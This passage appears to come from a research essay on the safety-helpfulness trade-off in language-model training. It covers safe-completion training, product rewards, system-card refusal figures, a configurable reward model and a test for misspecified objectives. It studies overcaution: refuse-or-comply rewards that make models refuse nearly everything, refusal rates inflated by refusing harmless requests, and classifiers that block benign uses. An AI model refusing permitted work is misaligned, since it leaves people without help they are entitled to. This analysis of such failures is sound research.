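The safety score s runs from 0 for a severe policy violation to 1 for full compliance, with borderline answers in between. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. For the car-thief question, the full answer earns nothing because s is 0, a bare refusal earns almost nothing because h is close to 0, and the safe overview earns 0.6.

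OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, the model refused any request for advice on wrongdoing, or anything closely resembling one. The new policy permits a broad overview of car theft, which the old policy ruled out.

### The production comparison and the controlled one

Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 thinking. They also trained two models similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. These two had the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and remaining post-training data. All four models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Dual-use requests, like the car-thief question, have both legitimate and harmful uses.

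| Type of request | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness | o3 to GPT-5 thinking: safety | o3 to GPT-5 thinking: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point higher (1–4 scale) | 10 points higher | Higher |

Models with safe-completion training were safer on dual-use requests in both the controlled and production comparisons, so the training probably contributed to GPT-5's nine-point gain over o3 on those requests. But the controlled pair were about equally safe on malicious requests, with a small decline on illicit ones after safe-completion training. Most of GPT-5's ten-point gain on malicious requests may therefore come from its other differences from o3, unless stronger models learn more from the new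 training, as Yuan and colleagues suspect.

On 620 biology prompts, where a detailed answer could help someone cause serious harm, the two models in the controlled pair were equally safe, but the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. GPT-5 thinking was both safer and more helpful than o3. The potential harm was moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5 thinking's unsafe answers, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

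The controlled experiment measures the effect of the whole safety-training package and doesn't separate the effects of the new reward, the new example answers and the rewritten policy. It also compares only one model of each kind, without a sweep, so it can't show how far the frontier moved.

The scoring may also favour the new package. The automatic safety judge applied OpenAI's content policy, and the helpfulness judge gave 1 point to a bare refusal, 2 to a response that only taught the user about safety, and 3 to one that offered useful alternatives. Replacing bare refusals with safety explanations would therefore raise the helpfulness score on malicious requests by one point without giving users any more of what they asked for. Safe-completion training explicitly rewards such explanations.

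As a more independent test, human reviewers compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing the policy or the models' names. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The safe-completion model's average safety rating, on a scale from 0 to 3, was only slightly higher (2.57 against 2.51), but its share of clearly unsafe ratings was a third lower. The 95% confidence intervals for the average ratings don't overlap, though they don't cover variation between training runs.

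The reviewers preferred GPT-5 thinking to o3 at almost the same rate, 56% to 32%. The new safety training could therefore account for much of the production gain in helpfulness on these prompts.

### What system cards report

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, rarely compare two models that differ in only one respect. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5's faster model was significantly safer than GPT-4o on illicit requests, and credits safe-completions for the gain. The same model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the exploitative outputs low in severity. These tests count any response that isn't unsafe as a success, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

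OpenAI reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in Yi and colleagues' theory of hazard discrimination, a model could make the same gain just by becoming more willing to refuse. If such a model had answered 98% of similar but harmless requests before, it would now answer about 87%. Astra may well be better at recognising attacks, but only its over-refusal rate on comparable harmless requests could confirm this. OpenAI also gave Astra new robustness training and a refusal boundary that can become stricter for users it considers high-risk, so the comparison combines several changes.

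Anthropic's cards more often report both kinds of error. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic gives a harmless-response rate of 98.76%, up from 97.27% for Opus 4, and separately reports how often the model refuses benign requests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that in cyber tests with its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones, which could be movement along a frontier. A month later, it reported that Opus 5 had high harmless-response rates and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. This is a better combination, but these rates alone don't show what caused it.

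A deployed system's limits can also come from outside the model. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for separate classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, and accepted that they would also block some benign uses. A test of the model alone would not detect those refusals.

### A reward model with the policy as an input

In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing only the objective. Their reward model, CSRM, takes a written safety policy as input along with the conversation, so developers can change the rules without retraining it. To train it, they paired real conversations with altered policies. If they added a rule that a response broke, the response's label changed from safe to unsafe. They also used stricter and more lenient wordings of the same rule to train CSRM to distinguish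 mild violations from severe ones.

They then trained Mistral 7B to follow each of five policies, for settings such as film production and language learning. The reward was again a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. The safety score came from CSRM, from an ordinary Llama model given the policy, or from Llama Guard, a classifier trained on a fixed set of harm categories. They ran the training separately with Reward Distillation, which builds on DPO, and with REINFORCE++, which is on-policy. The table shows the published results averaged over the five policies, with safety first and helpfulness second.

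| Source of the safety reward | Reward Distillation | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.70 / 4.83 | 0.73 / 4.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 / 4.12 | 0.90 / 3.61 |
| CSRM | 0.88 / 4.30 | 0.81 / 4.80 |

On these averages, changing the reward sometimes improves both scores, but changing the algorithm never does. CSRM dominates Llama 3.1 under Reward Distillation and Llama Guard under REINFORCE++. With REINFORCE++, CSRM is less safe than Llama 3.1 on all five policies, but it is more helpful than random routing between the Llama 3.1 and Llama Guard models, which would reach a helpfulness of only about 4.07 at CSRM's level of safety.

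This is good evidence that the reward caused part of the trade-off. Llama Guard adapts poorly to unfamiliar policies, and ordinary instruction-following models tend to label too many responses unsafe. A model that fully optimized a reward from either source would follow the wrong rules or refuse too often.

The evidence for a better frontier is weaker, because most of these results are single points. Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of CSRM's safety score for only one policy, and they report that CSRM dominates the other reward models for that policy. Llama Guard's REINFORCE++ results are identical to three decimal places for two of the policies, which suggests a copying error.

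### A trade-off that comes from the objective

These cases suggest a third explanation for a trade-off, besides weak training and a genuine conflict between safety and helpfulness. The objective may be misspecified, so that the model that maximizes it isn't the one its developers want. A better optimizer can't remove this kind of trade-off, but the two goals don't genuinely conflict, because some responses score well on both.

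In the toy example with the rare partial answer, suppose a refuse-or-comply reward gives 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. At τ = 0.1, the optimal model refuses almost every time, and the partial answer, which the reference model gives 2% of the time, practically disappears. If the developers instead classify the request as acceptable and reward only the full answer, the model almost always gives that harmful answer. Under either reward, a perfect optimizer would therefore give the partial answer, which is the best response, less often than the reference model does.

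With the reward h · s, the partial answer scores 0.8 and the other two score 0. At the same τ, the optimal model gives the partial answer 98% of the time. An equally weighted sum of safety and helpfulness reaches 98% only at τ = 0.05, because it scores the partial answer only 0.4 higher than the alternatives. The form of the reward changes how far the model drifts as well as which response it prefers, so experimenters need to match the KL divergence when they compare rewards.

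Misspecification, unlike over-optimization, can occur even when the reward measures exactly what the developers asked for. Developers can also misspecify an objective by filtering preference data until no label depends on helpfulness.

Even a small term in the reward can be enough to affect a model's safety. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes training a model to ask clarifying questions about requests that combine text and images. The researchers borrowed a reward that included a bonus for finishing in fewer turns, and found that it discouraged questions when they were needed for safety. With a limit of four turns, each extra turn would reduce the bonus by a third of its maximum. They gave the bonus a small weight and added a penalty for refusing harmless requests. When that penalty was about as large as the safety reward, early versions of the model swung between over-refusal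 and unsafe answers.

A new objective can be misspecified too. Uppaal and colleagues tested 20 models on dual-use prompts and judged 58% of high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of answers to a safer version of the task. This suggests that a policy shouldn't treat a high-level answer as safe just because it leaves out the steps. The gap between 58% and 52% doesn't show that abstraction increases harm, since models may give high-level answers mainly to the riskier prompts.

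GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, had the highest safety-gated helpfulness on these prompts, at 0.63 compared with an average of 0.48. When the researchers showed it the prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate, it often chose a constrained answer or a refusal. Those failures look more like incomplete training than a misspecified objective, because the model could identify a better type of response than the one it gave.

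### Testing for a misspecified objective

The direct test is to train two copies of the same reference model, one on the old objective and one on the new, using the same optimizer, data budget and KL divergence. A judge that had no part in either objective then scores both models for safety and helpfulness. Experimenters should also calculate the new model's value on the old objective, which is its average old reward minus the KL penalty.

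| Result for the model trained on the new objective | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Better on both outside scores, lower value on the old objective | The old objective was misspecified, because it ranks the better model lower |
| Better on both outside scores, higher value on the old objective | The old training run failed to find a model that its own objective prefers |
| Better on one outside score and worse on the other | The new objective may only have chosen another point on the same frontier |
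| Better on the new reward but not on the outside scores | The model has exploited the new reward, or the reward measures something else |

The old model may also have been undertrained, so the experiment should include runs with a stronger optimizer or a larger budget for both objectives. If the gap stays the same when the old objective gets more compute, weak optimization is an unlikely cause of the gap.

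For safe-completions, experimenters could also separate the effect of the policy from that of the reward by training four models, pairing both the old and new policies with each of two rewards, refuse-or-comply and h · s. They could trace a frontier for the product reward by using h · sᵏ and varying k. Suppose a slightly too detailed answer has h = 0.8 and s = 0.8, while a safe overview has h = 0.6 and s = 1. At k = 1, the detailed answer scores higher, 0.64 to 0.60. At k = 2, the overview scores higher, 0.60 to 0.51.

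Some changes are hard to classify as changes to either the objective or the optimizer. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) reward a model for exploring harmful ideas in its private reasoning and for then giving a safe answer. When they applied the sum of both rewards to every token, the reasoning became increasingly harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Applying each reward only to its own part of the response prevented this without making the final answers less safe. They report a better balance between safety and over-refusal than TARS, but they changed both the rewards and how training assigns them to tokens, which a fair test would vary separately.

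The outside judge needs checking most carefully on dual-use requests. Uppaal and colleagues compared their automatic judge's harm ratings with those of human annotators on a four-level scale. The average error was 0.78 on dual-use prompts and about 0.2 on benign and malicious ones. The annotators also disagreed most about the dual-use prompts.

Part of that disagreement may be about values. If a developer considers any discussion of criminal methods unsafe, the overview of car theft counts as unsafe, so answering the question does conflict with safety. In that case, the old refuse-or-comply objective wasn't misspecified for that request. Experimenters therefore have to choose the judge's definition of harm before the comparison and apply it to both models.
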